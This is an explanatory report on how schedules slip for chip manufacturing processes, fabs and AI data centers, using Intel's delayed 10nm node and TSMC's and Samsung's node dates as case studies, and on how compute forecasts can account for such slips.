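# Schedule slips in chip processes, fabs and AI data centers, and how to allow for them in compute forecasts

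## The steps to a running AI cluster and how to measure a slip

AI models run on large collections of specialized chips. Compute, the amount of calculation those chips can do, is one of the main inputs to AI progress, so people who forecast AI capabilities often start by forecasting compute. For the next few years, they do this mostly by adding up what companies have promised to build and when. Chipmakers give dates for new manufacturing processes, developers for data centers, and utilities for power. Many of these dates slip, some by years, so a forecast that assumes they will all be met will show too much compute too early.

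### From chip process to running cluster

The chain starts with a process node, a generation of chip-making technology sold under a name such as 10nm, N3 or 18A. (The names once described the size of a feature on the chip, but no longer do.) Engineers develop a recipe for building transistors on a disc of silicon, the wafer, precisely enough that a good share of the chips work. That share is called the yield. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the companies whose promises matter most here. TSMC's next full step after its 2-nanometer node is called A14. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

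Part of that time goes into the fab, the factory that makes the chips. The company that owns the process usually makes the promises about the fab too. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built on new sites worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average for the United States in 2010–2020 was 918 days, or about 30 months. Exyte, a firm that builds fabs, puts the American figure at 38 months, according to Semiconductor Digest, and cites one very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months. Some of the gap between 30 and 38 months exists because Exyte counts permitting and design and VerWey does not.

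An accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Nvidia and Google design these chips and announce their launch dates, but rely on other companies' fabs to make them. A designer tapes out a chip when it hands the finished design to the fab. Wei said in July 2026 that customers were already taping out chips for A14, which TSMC plans to have in volume production in 2028, so a designer who wants to be early on a new node commits to it a couple of years ahead. Such a chip has to wait if the process is late, while a chip on an established node is subject only to its own delays.

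Server makers then mount the accelerators in racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the largest sites. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so the racks cannot run until the building has liquid cooling. Installing them is fairly quick. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers interior work, racks and networking.

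Developers put up the building while they wait for the chips. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18 months as a typical build time. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Projects can also finish early. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years.

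A utility or grid operator makes a separate promise to supply power. It has to carry out interconnection, which covers the studies, agreements and equipment that connect a site to the grid. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* lists grid availability, along with permits, environmental reviews and land, among the matters that often take years to settle. Some developers avoid part of the wait by generating power on site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Once a hall has power, cooling and racks, technicians join the machines into one network to form a running cluster. A cloud company or an AI lab will have promised this cluster to its customers or investors.

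The steps in this chain overlap, so their delays do not simply add up. A process node that is a year late can delay every chip planned for it. But if a building is four months late and its grid connection is six months late, the cluster is six months late, because the two delays run in parallel. For the same reason, good news about one step is of little use in a forecast while another step is unfinished.

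### Which milestone the date refers to

A statement that a new process will be "ready in 2027" could refer to any of several events, which can be a year or more apart.

First samples are working chips from an early run. In 2024 Intel announced that its first products on the 18A process had powered on and booted operating systems less than two quarters after tape-out. That was evidence that the design and the process worked, but a few working chips leave the yield unknown. Risk production comes later. Kevin O'Buckley, who ran Intel's foundry services, said the company enters it when the technology is ready for Intel to freeze the process (TechPowerUp, 2025). Intel's *Vision Highlights* calls it the final stage before volume production. TSMC has scheduled A14 for risk production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so a forecaster who mistook the first date for the second would expect the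 chips about a year too soon.

Volume production means making chips at a yield and scale that can supply customers. A compute forecast needs the date this begins, but each company decides for itself when it has reached that point. First revenue is easier to check because it appears in the accounts, but it can come before or after volume production. A company may sell a small batch long before it can make the chip in quantity, as Intel did with its 10nm process. Revenue may also trail production. In the second quarter of 2026, the 2-nanometer node brought in 3 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30 percent for the 3-nanometer node, while the company's stock of unsold goods was growing, mainly because of the 2-nanometer ramp.

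At a data center, groundbreaking is the start of land clearing or construction. A finished shell has a roof and walls but may have no power, cooling or computers. Energized capacity is the part of a site that has power and can run computers, and the full campus is everything the developer announced. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that satellite images show land clearing and roofs quite well, so outsiders can date those steps without the company's help. The start of operation is harder to date. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computing clusters first come online. If Epoch AI sees no cooling or power equipment 150 days after the roof goes on, it postpones its estimate until there is evidence of both.

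The gap between a campus's first operation and its full operation can be long. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that a first phase at Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating in March 2026 and that the full site would be operating by September 2027, eighteen months later. A headline saying that Fairwater had opened could refer to either date.

Announced capacity is what a developer says a site will have. Cloud companies also publish contracted capacity, which they have secured but mostly not switched on. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives over 850 megawatts of active power at the end of 2025, against about 3.1 gigawatts under contract. By mid-2026 the company had 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 contracted, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026). Nebius (2025) expected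 2.5 gigawatts of contracted capacity in 2026 but only 0.8 to 1 gigawatt connected and fully built by the end of that year, so a projection that used the contracted figure would overcount by a factor of two and a half to three.

"One gigawatt" can refer to IT power, which is what the computers can draw, or to facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead and is 20 to 50 percent higher. In May 2026, Quartz (2026), drawing on Epoch AI's research, wrote that five data centers of a gigawatt or more would come online that year. Two sites in Epoch's public data exceed a gigawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 megawatts, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037. Stargate Abilene has 824. Across the 99 sites in Epoch's data, facility power is about 1.3 times IT power, and at that ratio Abilene would also pass a gigawatt. Epoch uses facility power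 for its gigawatt milestone, so three is probably the fairer count to compare with Quartz's five.

### Baseline date, slip and slip ratio

The baseline date for a milestone is the promised date from which the slip is measured, by default the first one the company made public. The slip is the time from the baseline date to the date the company reached that same milestone. The slip ratio is the actual duration divided by the promised duration, both counted from the announcement.

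Suppose a developer announces in January 2024 that a site will be ready in January 2026, later moves the date to April 2026, and delivers the site in July 2026. Measured against the first date, the slip is 6 months, and the slip ratio is 30/24 = 1.25 because the developer promised 24 months and took 30. Measured against the revised date, the slip is only 3 months and the ratio is 30/27, or about 1.11. Both calculations are correct, but a company that revises its dates often enough can show almost no slip against the latest one, so the first public date is the better default.

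The ratio helps in comparing projects of different lengths. A six-month delay is large for a one-year build (a ratio of 1.5) but small for a five-year one (1.1). Its weakness is that it depends on when the company announces an opening date. If a developer waits until the roof is on to promise an opening in six months, and then takes nine, the ratio is also 1.5, although the site is only three months late.

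Some slips are hard to measure. If a project has passed its date and is still unfinished, only its minimum slip is known. Leaving such projects out makes the average slip look too small, because the worst cases are missing. A developer can also keep a date by building less. Crusoe, the company building Abilene, cut its plans for another Texas site, Goodnight, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Often there is no baseline schedule to measure against. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, but Stargate, Amazon, Meta and Vantage do not share their timelines, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. The measurable slips therefore come disproportionately from companies that are open about their schedules.

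The measured delay for a group of projects can depend heavily on how it is summarized. Suppose five sites are due on the same day, four of 100 megawatts and one of 600. If the four small sites open on time and the large one opens ten months late, 20 percent of the projects and 60 percent of the capacity are late. The average delay is 2 months per project, or 6 months when weighted by capacity. The capacity-weighted figure is closest to what a compute forecaster wants. If instead the large site opens on time and each small one is a month late, 80 percent of the projects are late, but the capacity-weighted delay is less than two weeks.

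News coverage mixes these measures. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that year's data-center delays. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reported the estimate as 30 to 50 percent of 140 projects, which together came to 16 gigawatts. Axios also led with the share of projects, but added that up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts, more than two-thirds, showed no sign of construction.

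### Why companies miss dates

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of missed schedules. Their examples included engineers' estimates of repair times at power stations. They blamed the internal approach, in which a planner works through the parts of the job at hand and ignores how similar jobs turned out. Each possible disturbance looks unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be substantial. For example, if seven independent steps each have a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all seven do is only 48 percent. They argued that adding a margin for slippage rarely fixes this, because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. They recommended an external approach, in which the planner starts from the base rate,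 meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and considers how long such projects usually last. They also noticed that different kinds of projects are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute overrun, which is a good argument for the slip ratio. Their advice had not been systematically tested in 1977.

The planning fallacy is an honest error of optimism, in which the people who set a date believe it. They may even know that similar predictions have often been wrong. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes people who are rather pessimistic about such predictions in general but optimistic about the task in front of them. Penalties for lateness don't rule out the fallacy, since Kahneman and Tversky observed that it often persists even when underestimating harms the planner.

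A company may also deliberately overstate its progress by publishing a date it does not expect to keep, because an early date helps it win customers or raise money. Outsiders can't easily tell this from optimism, but what the company has already paid for is a useful clue. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, describes an oversupply of early-stage projects that developers and landowners announce based on preliminary power estimates, often without financing, interconnection studies or equipment orders. Some of them may be sincere, but none has good grounds for a completion date.

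Outside obstacles can delay even a carefully and honestly planned project. Hiar names power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Shortages of grid equipment matter for a forecast because they delay many sites at once, so early projects in a region or year will not necessarily offset late ones.

Finally, a company may choose to wait because demand has changed. When an analyst asked Wei in July 2026 when TSMC would bring on the capacity from another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, he answered that the schedule would "depend on the market situation". TSMC could build faster than planned in a strong market and slower in a weak one, where the slip would be a business decision rather than the result of a problem at the site. Base rates drawn from fabs that owners postponed during a slump will therefore overstate the delay to expect in a boom, when owners are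 in a hurry to build.

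## Intel's 10-nanometer node and how to check a process date

In the early 2010s Intel made its processors in its own fabs and led every other chipmaker in manufacturing. It lost that lead with its 10nm process, which entered volume production nearly three years later than planned, after Intel had postponed it several times. Its executives had to explain each delay to investors, so an outsider can follow the slip almost year by year.

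### The promised dates

Bit-tech's *Intel details 10nm, 7nm, 5nm process roadmap* (2012) reports that Intel published a roadmap in May 2012 with 10nm and its successors arriving from 2015 onward. Mark Bohr, who ran process architecture at Intel, spoke at the company's developer forum that September. CRN's *Intel Charts Course To 10nm Chips By 2015* (2012) reports that he gave 2015 as the date for 10nm processors. Merritt (2012) interviewed Bohr after the talk and wrote "2015 or later" in *Intel sees quad-patterned path to 10 nm chips*, so 2015 was not a firm date.

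The next date was the second half of 2016. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) and the EE Times article *Intel's Path to 10nm* (Shilov, 2020) both give 2016 as Intel's original plan. In the spring of 2015, however, an Intel spokesman told Semiconductor Engineering, for *The Week In Review*, that the company had disclosed no schedule for 10nm. Still, 2016 fitted Intel's habit of starting a new node every two years, since 14nm production had begun in 2014.

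In July 2015, Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, moved the company's first 10nm product, a processor called Cannon Lake, to the second half of 2017 (*Q2 FY2015 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2015). He was unusually clear about the milestone, telling an analyst that he meant millions of units and a large percentage of Intel's processors, not samples or small volumes.

Over the next two years Intel kept the date but promised less for it. In March 2017 Mistry (2017) told investors, in the slides *10 nm technology leadership*, that 10nm was on track to "commence manufacturing" in the second half of the year, a much weaker promise than millions of units. In October, on Intel's *INTC Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Krzanich promised one low-volume part by the end of the year and high volume in the second half of 2018. The following January an Intel executive announced that the company had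 met its goal of shipping 10nm processors in 2017, as Cutress (2018) reported in *Intel Mentions 10nm, Briefly*. Intel had met the goal it set in October, but not the one from July 2015.

In April, on Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich moved volume production to 2019 but declined to say which half of the year when an analyst asked. Ice Lake, the first 10nm family that people could buy in quantity, came out in mid-2019. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Qualifying 10nm Ice Lake CPUs, Expects First Full-Year Revenue Decrease* (2019), Krzanich's successor, Bob Swan, called it "our first volume 10nm product", which effectively conceded that Cannon Lake had not been one.

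The size of the slip depends on the baseline date and on whether Cannon Lake counts. Taking the middle of each promised period gives:

| Baseline date | Slip to first Cannon Lake shipments (end of 2017) | Slip to Ice Lake (mid-2019) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 2.5 years | about 4 years |
| Second half of 2016 | about 1.25 years | about 2.75 years |

A compute forecast should use the right-hand column. According to Shilov (2020), the only known Cannon Lake model, a dual-core processor without integrated graphics, never reached the mass market, and Intel quietly dropped it in early 2020. He puts the whole delay at 2.5 to 3 years, in line with the 2016 baseline. Which row to use is less clear. A plan based on Bohr's talk in 2012 would have been wrong by four years, but his date of "2015 or later" was not a firm commitment.

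The slip ratio is easiest to defend for the July 2015 promise, because Krzanich gave both a date and a milestone. He promised volume in about 27 months and Intel took about 48, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio is about 2.4 if measured from Bohr's 2012 talk.

### What went wrong in the process

A fab draws a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Intel's machines used 193-nanometer ultraviolet light. The tightest lines planned for the 10nm process were 34 to 36 nanometers apart, center to center, which is too close for this light to draw in a single exposure.

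Multiple patterning gets around the limit by building up one dense pattern in several passes. Intel used a version called self-aligned quadruple patterning for three critical layers, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018). Engineers print widely spaced lines, grow a thin spacer along both sides of each one, and strip the original lines away, which leaves twice as many. Then they repeat the process, so each printed line becomes four. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, can print much finer lines in one exposure, but they were not ready for a process due in 2016. Intel needed four to six rounds of patterning for some features. Each round lengthens production, raises the cost and adds another chance of defects.

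Intel made this harder by aiming to fit 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area as on 14nm. Krzanich said that the 14nm target had been 2.4 and that other chipmakers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0. Mistry's slides show how Intel planned to reach 2.7. Shorter circuit cells (0.68 times the old height) and closer gates (0.78 times the old spacing) would cut a circuit's area to about 0.53 of what it had been, roughly the usual halving. Two further changes were supposed to save another 20 percent and another 10 percent. Together, these give 0.53 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.38 of the old area, close to the 0.37 needed for 2.7 times the density.

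The 10 percent gain came from a technique called contact over active gate. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches it on and off, and a metal contact connects it to the wiring above. Chipmakers had placed this contact off to one side, where there was room for it. Intel put it directly over the working part of the transistor, which saves space but leaves little margin for error. This also took three extra manufacturing steps, according to MacSurfer's *IEDM 2017* (2017).

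Intel also switched the two lowest layers of wiring to cobalt. In very thin wires, cobalt has less resistance than tungsten and holds up better against electromigration, in which the current gradually pushes metal atoms out of place. But the cobalt has to fill very narrow trenches without leaving gaps. Shilov (2020) quotes an engineer at the toolmaker Applied Materials who said that inspectors need to find gaps as small as 5 nanometers. Optical inspection tools can't detect gaps that small, and the electron-beam tools that can are slow.

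Mistry gave an economic reason for taking on so much at once. Multiple patterning makes each wafer more expensive, and new nodes were taking longer than two years, so Intel wanted more transistors from each node to keep the cost per transistor falling on schedule. This reasoning was somewhat circular, because the extra density required more multiple patterning.

Intel confirmed only part of this diagnosis. In July 2015, Krzanich named multiple patterning and unspecified changes in materials. On a call in April 2018, he blamed multiple patterning, the lack of EUV and the density target, and admitted, "we bit off a little too much". An analyst on the call suggested that the design libraries (the standard circuit blocks engineers use to build a chip) might be flawed. Krzanich denied it, arguing that Intel could not have shipped working chips if the libraries were flawed.

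The claims that cobalt and the gate contacts caused trouble come from outside Intel. Shilov (2020) reports that some observers blamed cobalt, while others blamed quadruple patterning of the wiring, which no other chipmaker used on its 7nm or 10nm node. Demerjian (2018), who runs the site SemiAccurate, also wrote that Intel had a cobalt problem. The best physical evidence is from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart. Its analysts found that Intel had revised the process for Ice Lake, simplifying the wiring and changing the layout of the contacts to improve yields. Engineers don't usually rework parts of a process that are going well, so the contacts and wiring were probably part of the trouble, though the evidence against cobalt itself is weaker.

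### Why small chips come first

One badly placed defect can ruin a chip, so a large chip is more likely to fail than a small one. Let A be the chip's area in square centimeters and D the defect density, meaning the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter. A chip then has A × D fatal defects on average. If they land at random, the share of chips that have none, which is the yield Y, is

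Y = exp(−A × D)

At a density of 0.5 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−0.35), or about 70 percent, for a 0.7 cm² chip and exp(−3), or about 5 percent, for a 6 cm² chip made on the same line. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so, ignoring waste at the edges, it would give around 700 working small chips or six working large ones.

The formula also shows why extra patterning steps reduce yield so much, since defects from separate steps add up. Suppose each additional exposure leaves 0.05 fatal defects per square centimeter, and a process needs five additional exposures. D rises by 0.25, and the fab gets 84 percent as many working small chips as before but only 22 percent as many large ones.

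Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips intact than the formula predicts, and a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. The formula therefore underestimates how many large chips can be sold, but larger chips still have lower yields. A company with a troubled process can sell small laptop chips long before it can sell large server chips at a reasonable cost. For the 6 cm² chip to match the small one's 70 percent yield, the fab would have to cut D from 0.5 to about 0.06, roughly an eighth of its current level.

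Intel's 10nm Ice Lake chips reached laptops in mid-2019 with up to four cores. Intel planned the first shipments of the server version for the first half of 2020, then delayed them to later that year. Shilov (2020) could only speculate about the reason, but noted that a defect density good enough for laptop chips may be too high for large server chips. AI accelerators are large too, so the date of a new node's first phone or laptop chip is a poor guide to when accelerators will be ready on it.

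Companies rarely publish their defect densities. In SemiAccurate's *Intel guts 10nm to get it out the door*, Demerjian cited unnamed sources who put early Cannon Lake yields at 8 to 10 percent, against the 50 to 60 percent that Intel expected of a new process. For a 0.7 cm² chip, a 9 percent yield implies about 3.4 defects per square centimeter, while Intel's expected yields imply 0.7 to 1. At 3.4 defects per square centimeter, a 6 cm² chip would practically never work. But the yield figures are hard to check, and Demerjian's record on 10nm is mixed. He was right that Intel was reworking the process, but in October 2018 he reported that Intel had killed it, less than a year before Intel's 10nm Ice Lake chips came out.

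An outsider can more easily track the size of the largest chip a company sells in quantity. Tiger Lake, the laptop chip that followed Ice Lake, measured about 1.46 cm² by one estimate, compared with about 1.2 cm² for Intel's usual quad-core chips. Shilov (2020) took the larger size as a sign that 10nm yields were improving.

### Signs that a process date will slip

A fab has to buy and install its equipment well before volume production, so late equipment is one of the earliest signs of a delay. In the spring of 2015, sources told Semiconductor Engineering that Intel had put off buying tools for 10nm volume production from March to December. A few months later, the analyst Robert Maire wrote in SemiWiki's *Intel’s 10nm may be reliving the 14nm elongated delay issue* (2015) that he had heard Intel was pushing more of the ramp deep into 2016. In June, Fox Business' *The Truth Comes Out* (2015)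 concluded that Intel was not confident enough in the process to prepare for volume. Intel confirmed the delay in July, and its finance chief, Stacy Smith, said it would buy some 10nm equipment later than it would have on a two-year schedule.

The reports were right that the schedule was slipping but gave little idea of how far. Semiconductor Engineering still thought volume production might begin in 2016. Maire also said Intel might be choosing to spend more slowly, which would look much like a delay from outside.

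On-time equipment deliveries are weaker evidence, because the equipment can stand idle. In April 2018 Swan, then the finance chief, said that Intel had brought in 10nm equipment without necessarily putting it to use. Krzanich added that about 80 percent of the company's equipment could move to the next node or back to the previous one, so even equipment in use may be making chips on another node. Tracking depreciation is more informative than counting deliveries, because Intel starts depreciating a tool when it switches it on. Swan explained this on Intel's *INTC Q4 2017 Earnings Call* (2018), and he expected the charges for 10nm to grow in the second half of 2018.

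New products on the old process are another warning. According to Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Finally Comes Clean on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Issues*, word that Intel was planning a third family of 14nm processors for 2016 got out before the July 2015 call and strengthened suspicions about 10nm. That family, Kaby Lake, took the place in the schedule where observers had expected Cannon Lake. Intel followed it with more 14nm families, including Coffee Lake in late 2017 and then Whiskey Lake and Cascade Lake, which it announced on the same call as the 2019 date. A company has to start designing such a product long before it launches, so the decision to make one is evidence of what its managers expect of the new process. Managers will naturally present the decision as good news. Krzanich said in 2018 that 14nm performance had improved by more than 70 percent since the first products, and that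 this gave Intel "breathing room" to fix 10nm.

Kaby Lake also broke a rhythm that Intel called tick-tock. In a "tick" year the company moved an existing processor design to a new process, and in the following "tock" year it put a new design on that process, so engineers never had to debug a new design and a new process at the same time. From 180nm in 1999 to 22nm in 2011, Intel started production on a new node every two years, but 14nm took three (Shilov, 2018). A forecaster in 2014 would have done better to give this latest interval much more weight than the six before it. Treating all seven equally would probably have led to a forecast of 10nm in 2016, but the conditions that had caused trouble at 14nm, more patterning steps and no EUV, still applied. Krzanich made this argument in July 2015, when he lengthened the cadence to 2.5 years, which was still too short. In early 2016 Intel formally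 replaced tick-tock with a three-step cycle that kept each process in use for longer.

When a company says it is shipping a new chip but won't say to whom, the volume is probably tiny. Intel named no customer for the 10nm processors it said it had shipped in 2017. It gave no unit numbers either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Announces 'In-Silicon' Fixes For Meltdown And Spectre Coming This Year* (2018). As of April 2018, Shilov had repeatedly asked Intel who the customer was and where anyone could buy the chips, and Intel had refused to tell him. Once a chip sells in volume, reviewers can buy it in shops and take it apart, so a company can't keep these details secret for long.

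Executives may not discuss yield problems in public until they announce the delay itself. In April 2018 Krzanich said that yields were improving more slowly than Intel had expected, but that Intel understood the problems and had defined the fixes. Those fixes still had to go through the fab and pass qualification, and he would not commit to a particular half-year. The slow rate of improvement was the important part for a forecaster, because a low yield is compatible with the promised date if it is rising on plan, but usually not if it is rising too slowly.

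### What the delay cost Intel

Intel's 10nm process was similar in many respects to N7, TSMC's first 7nm process. Intel had planned to reach volume production about two years before TSMC but reached it roughly a year after. In July 2015, Krzanich still expected Intel to keep its lead more or less intact despite the delay to 2017.

AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, has no fabs of its own and could switch its whole product line to TSMC's 7nm while Intel was still selling mostly 14nm chips. Intel spent billions of dollars on additional 14nm capacity to meet demand in 2018 and 2019, and did not expect to ship more 10nm products than 14nm ones even by the end of 2020. George Davis, who succeeded Swan as finance chief, said in 2020 that 10nm would be less productive than either 14nm or 22nm, according to Shilov (2020).

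The delay had little visible effect on Intel's sales at the time. On the April 2018 call, when it announced the move to 2019, Intel also raised its revenue forecast for the year by $2.5 billion, to $67.5 billion, and reported that data-center revenue had grown 24 percent. Customers kept buying improved 14nm chips, and later they could also buy AMD's. The three-year delay to a leading process therefore probably reduced the world's supply of compute by much less than its length would suggest. A forecaster who removed Intel's planned 10nm chips from the total without counting these substitutes would have overcorrected.

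## Roadmap dates and real dates for other leading-edge processes

Intel's 10nm slipped further than any other leading-edge process of the past dozen years, and Intel has missed its first roadmap date on every node since 14nm. TSMC has started each new node within about five months of its first date and Samsung within about seven, though Samsung's 3nm process then produced too few working chips to be of much use to customers.

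Each slip in the table below runs from the middle of the period the company first named to the date it declared volume production. For Intel's 10nm and 7nm, the slip runs from the first date that came with a product plan. Intel's 2012 roadmap had implied earlier dates for both, about 2017 for 7nm.

| Process | First date | Volume production | Slip | Changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14nm | 2013 | mid-2014 | about 1 year | Postponed in October 2013 over defects |
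| Intel 10nm | second half of 2016 | mid-2019 | about 2.75 years | Later versions renamed, one of them Intel 7 |
| Intel 7nm | 2021 | September 2023 | about 2.25 years | Renamed Intel 4 in 2021 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | never | no end date | Canceled in September 2024 |
| Intel 18A | early 2025 | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 9 months | Brought forward to late 2024, then missed |
| TSMC N7 | first half of 2018 | April 2018 | none | EUV version, N7+, followed in 2019 |
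| TSMC N5 | first half of 2020 | April 2020 | none | Refined as N4 |
| TSMC N3 | second half of 2022 | end of December 2022 | about 3 months | Most customers waited for N3E |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | fourth quarter of 2025 | 4 to 5 months | N2P and N2U to follow |
| TSMC A16 | second half of 2026 | expected around the end of 2026 | at least 3 months | Roadmap now lists it under 2027 |
| Samsung 3nm | late 2021 | June 2022 | about 7 months | First version renamed from 3GAE to SF3E |
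| Samsung 2nm | 2025 | late 2025 | up to 5 months | Sold as SF2 |

### Intel before and after 10nm

Intel's delays began at 14nm, the node before 10nm. In October 2013 Krzanich told investors that a defect problem had pushed 14nm production back by a quarter, into early 2014. Intel did not announce that the process was qualified and in volume production until August 2014, and many of the first processors reached buyers in 2015.

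The 7nm process was supposed to be easier than 10nm because Intel would use EUV light for the first time. In May 2019 Intel promised a first 7nm product in 2021. In July 2020 Swan, by then chief executive, told investors that yields were about twelve months behind the company's internal target and that processors would arrive about six months later than planned. The shorter product delay was a warning sign because it depended on Intel recovering half of the lost year, which it didn't do. High-volume production began in Ireland in September 2023, and the first processor, Meteor Lake, went on sale that December.

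By then 7nm was called Intel 4. Intel had renamed its nodes in July 2021, when an improved version of 10nm also became Intel 7. The old names had made Intel look further behind than it was, since its 10nm was comparable to TSMC's 7nm. But a forecaster who looks up "Intel 7" will find that it arrived in 2021, the year Intel had promised for 7nm, and may wrongly conclude that Intel kept its promise. Following a product, such as Meteor Lake, from one roadmap to the next is a safer way to measure a slip across a name change.

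At the same event, Intel announced two further nodes, 20A for 2024 and 18A for early 2025. They introduced two large changes at once. One was the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. In the older FinFET design, the gate covers only three sides of an upright fin, so it has less control over leaking current. The other change was backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and leaves the front for signals.

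Intel knew that this combination was risky. In 2023 it reported that it had tested backside power on a modified version of Intel 4, so that engineers could debug the wiring separately from the new transistor. This precaution may be one reason why 18A slipped by months while 10nm slipped by years. Intel still canceled 20A in September 2024, saying it would concentrate on 18A, and left outside manufacturers to make the processors it had planned for 20A.

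Risk production of 18A started in the spring of 2025 and high-volume production late that year, but yields still needed work. In June 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted that the 18A delay came partly from taking too big a step, according to *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews. Krzanich had admitted much the same about 10nm eight years earlier. Zinsner said Intel had decided to stabilize the chips' performance first and then raise the yield month by month. A month later, more than half a year after the declared start of volume production, Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relayed a report that Intel had fixed the large differences in yield between wafers, but judged that the process was "still not out of the woods".

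Intel's next node, 14A, looks better so far. Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reported that Intel expected to begin the high-volume ramp that year. Killian (2026), in *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*, reported that in November Intel reached version 0.9 of the process design kit, the set of rules and models that customers need to design a chip for the node. The most useful evidence is Zinsner's statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*, that defects were falling faster than Intel had expected, in a way the company had not seen since 22nm. This is Intel's own claim, and it is hard to judge without published defect figures.

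### Why TSMC's dates hold better

TSMC usually changes fewer things at a time. It made N7 without EUV, used EUV on a few layers of N7+ in 2019, and relied on it much more heavily for N5. It kept the FinFET for N3, although Samsung was moving to gate-all-around transistors. TSMC switched to gate-all-around at N2 and left backside power for A16.

A16 is therefore roughly the second of two steps that Intel took at once. It is essentially N2P, the refined version of N2, with the power wiring on the back. TSMC minimized changes to the gate structure and the standard circuit blocks on the front, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* (황, 2026). If the backside wiring goes wrong, customers can still use N2P. Intel offered no version of 20A or 18A with the power wiring on the front, so a problem with the backside wiring would have held up the whole node.

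The density gains are smaller too. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20 percent more onto a chip than N2, whereas Intel's target for 10nm was 2.7 times the density of 14nm. The two figures measure density differently, so the comparison is rough, but A14 is clearly the smaller step.

After the first version of a node, TSMC releases refinements that reuse most of the same design rules. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) describes N2U as a third-year extension of N2 that offers 3 to 4 percent more speed and works with circuit designs made for N2P. A13 will be a slightly shrunken version of A14. This approach lets TSMC start with a version that is good enough and leave some of the gains for later, but the first version may account for little of the node's eventual volume. The original N3, for example, was expensive, and most companies other than Apple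 waited for N3E, a simpler and somewhat less dense version that went into production about a year later.

Customers also help set the date. Apple has long been the first large buyer of TSMC's new nodes, and it launches phones every September, so a node has to be in production by about spring to be used in that year's phone. N7 and N5 both met that deadline. In 2021 Wei told investors that N3 would run three to four months behind the N5 cycle. That delay was enough for N3 to miss the 2022 iPhone, and Apple first used the process in September 2023.

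A16 has no such deadline, because its first buyers will be makers of AI chips. In April 2024, TSMC announced that A16 would enter production in the second half of 2026 (South China Morning Post, *TSMC says ‘A16’ tech to arrive in 2026*). Wei repeated the date in October 2025, this time for volume production (TrendForce, 2025). In April 2026, TSMC moved the node to 2027 on its roadmap. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president, said A16 would be ready in 2026 but that "actual product ramp depends on customers" (Tom's Hardware).

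This may well be true, but it replaces volume production with readiness, an easier milestone, much as Intel did with 10nm in 2017. Later reports are a little more favorable. The Korean article, which relied on a Taiwanese newspaper, said in August that TSMC had finished development and would start production in the fourth quarter. At a forum in Munich in late November, TSMC still expected volume production around the end of the year and the first chips about a year later, according to 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026). That Chinese report also names Nvidia's Feynman GPUs as the first A16 product. So whether TSMC is a few weeks or half a year late, a compute forecast should contain no A16 accelerators before about the end of 2027.

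### Does TSMC look punctual because it promises late?

A company that announces a date only when a process nearly works will rarely miss it. If TSMC did this and Intel did not, the difference between their records would be due more to when they announced dates than to their engineering.

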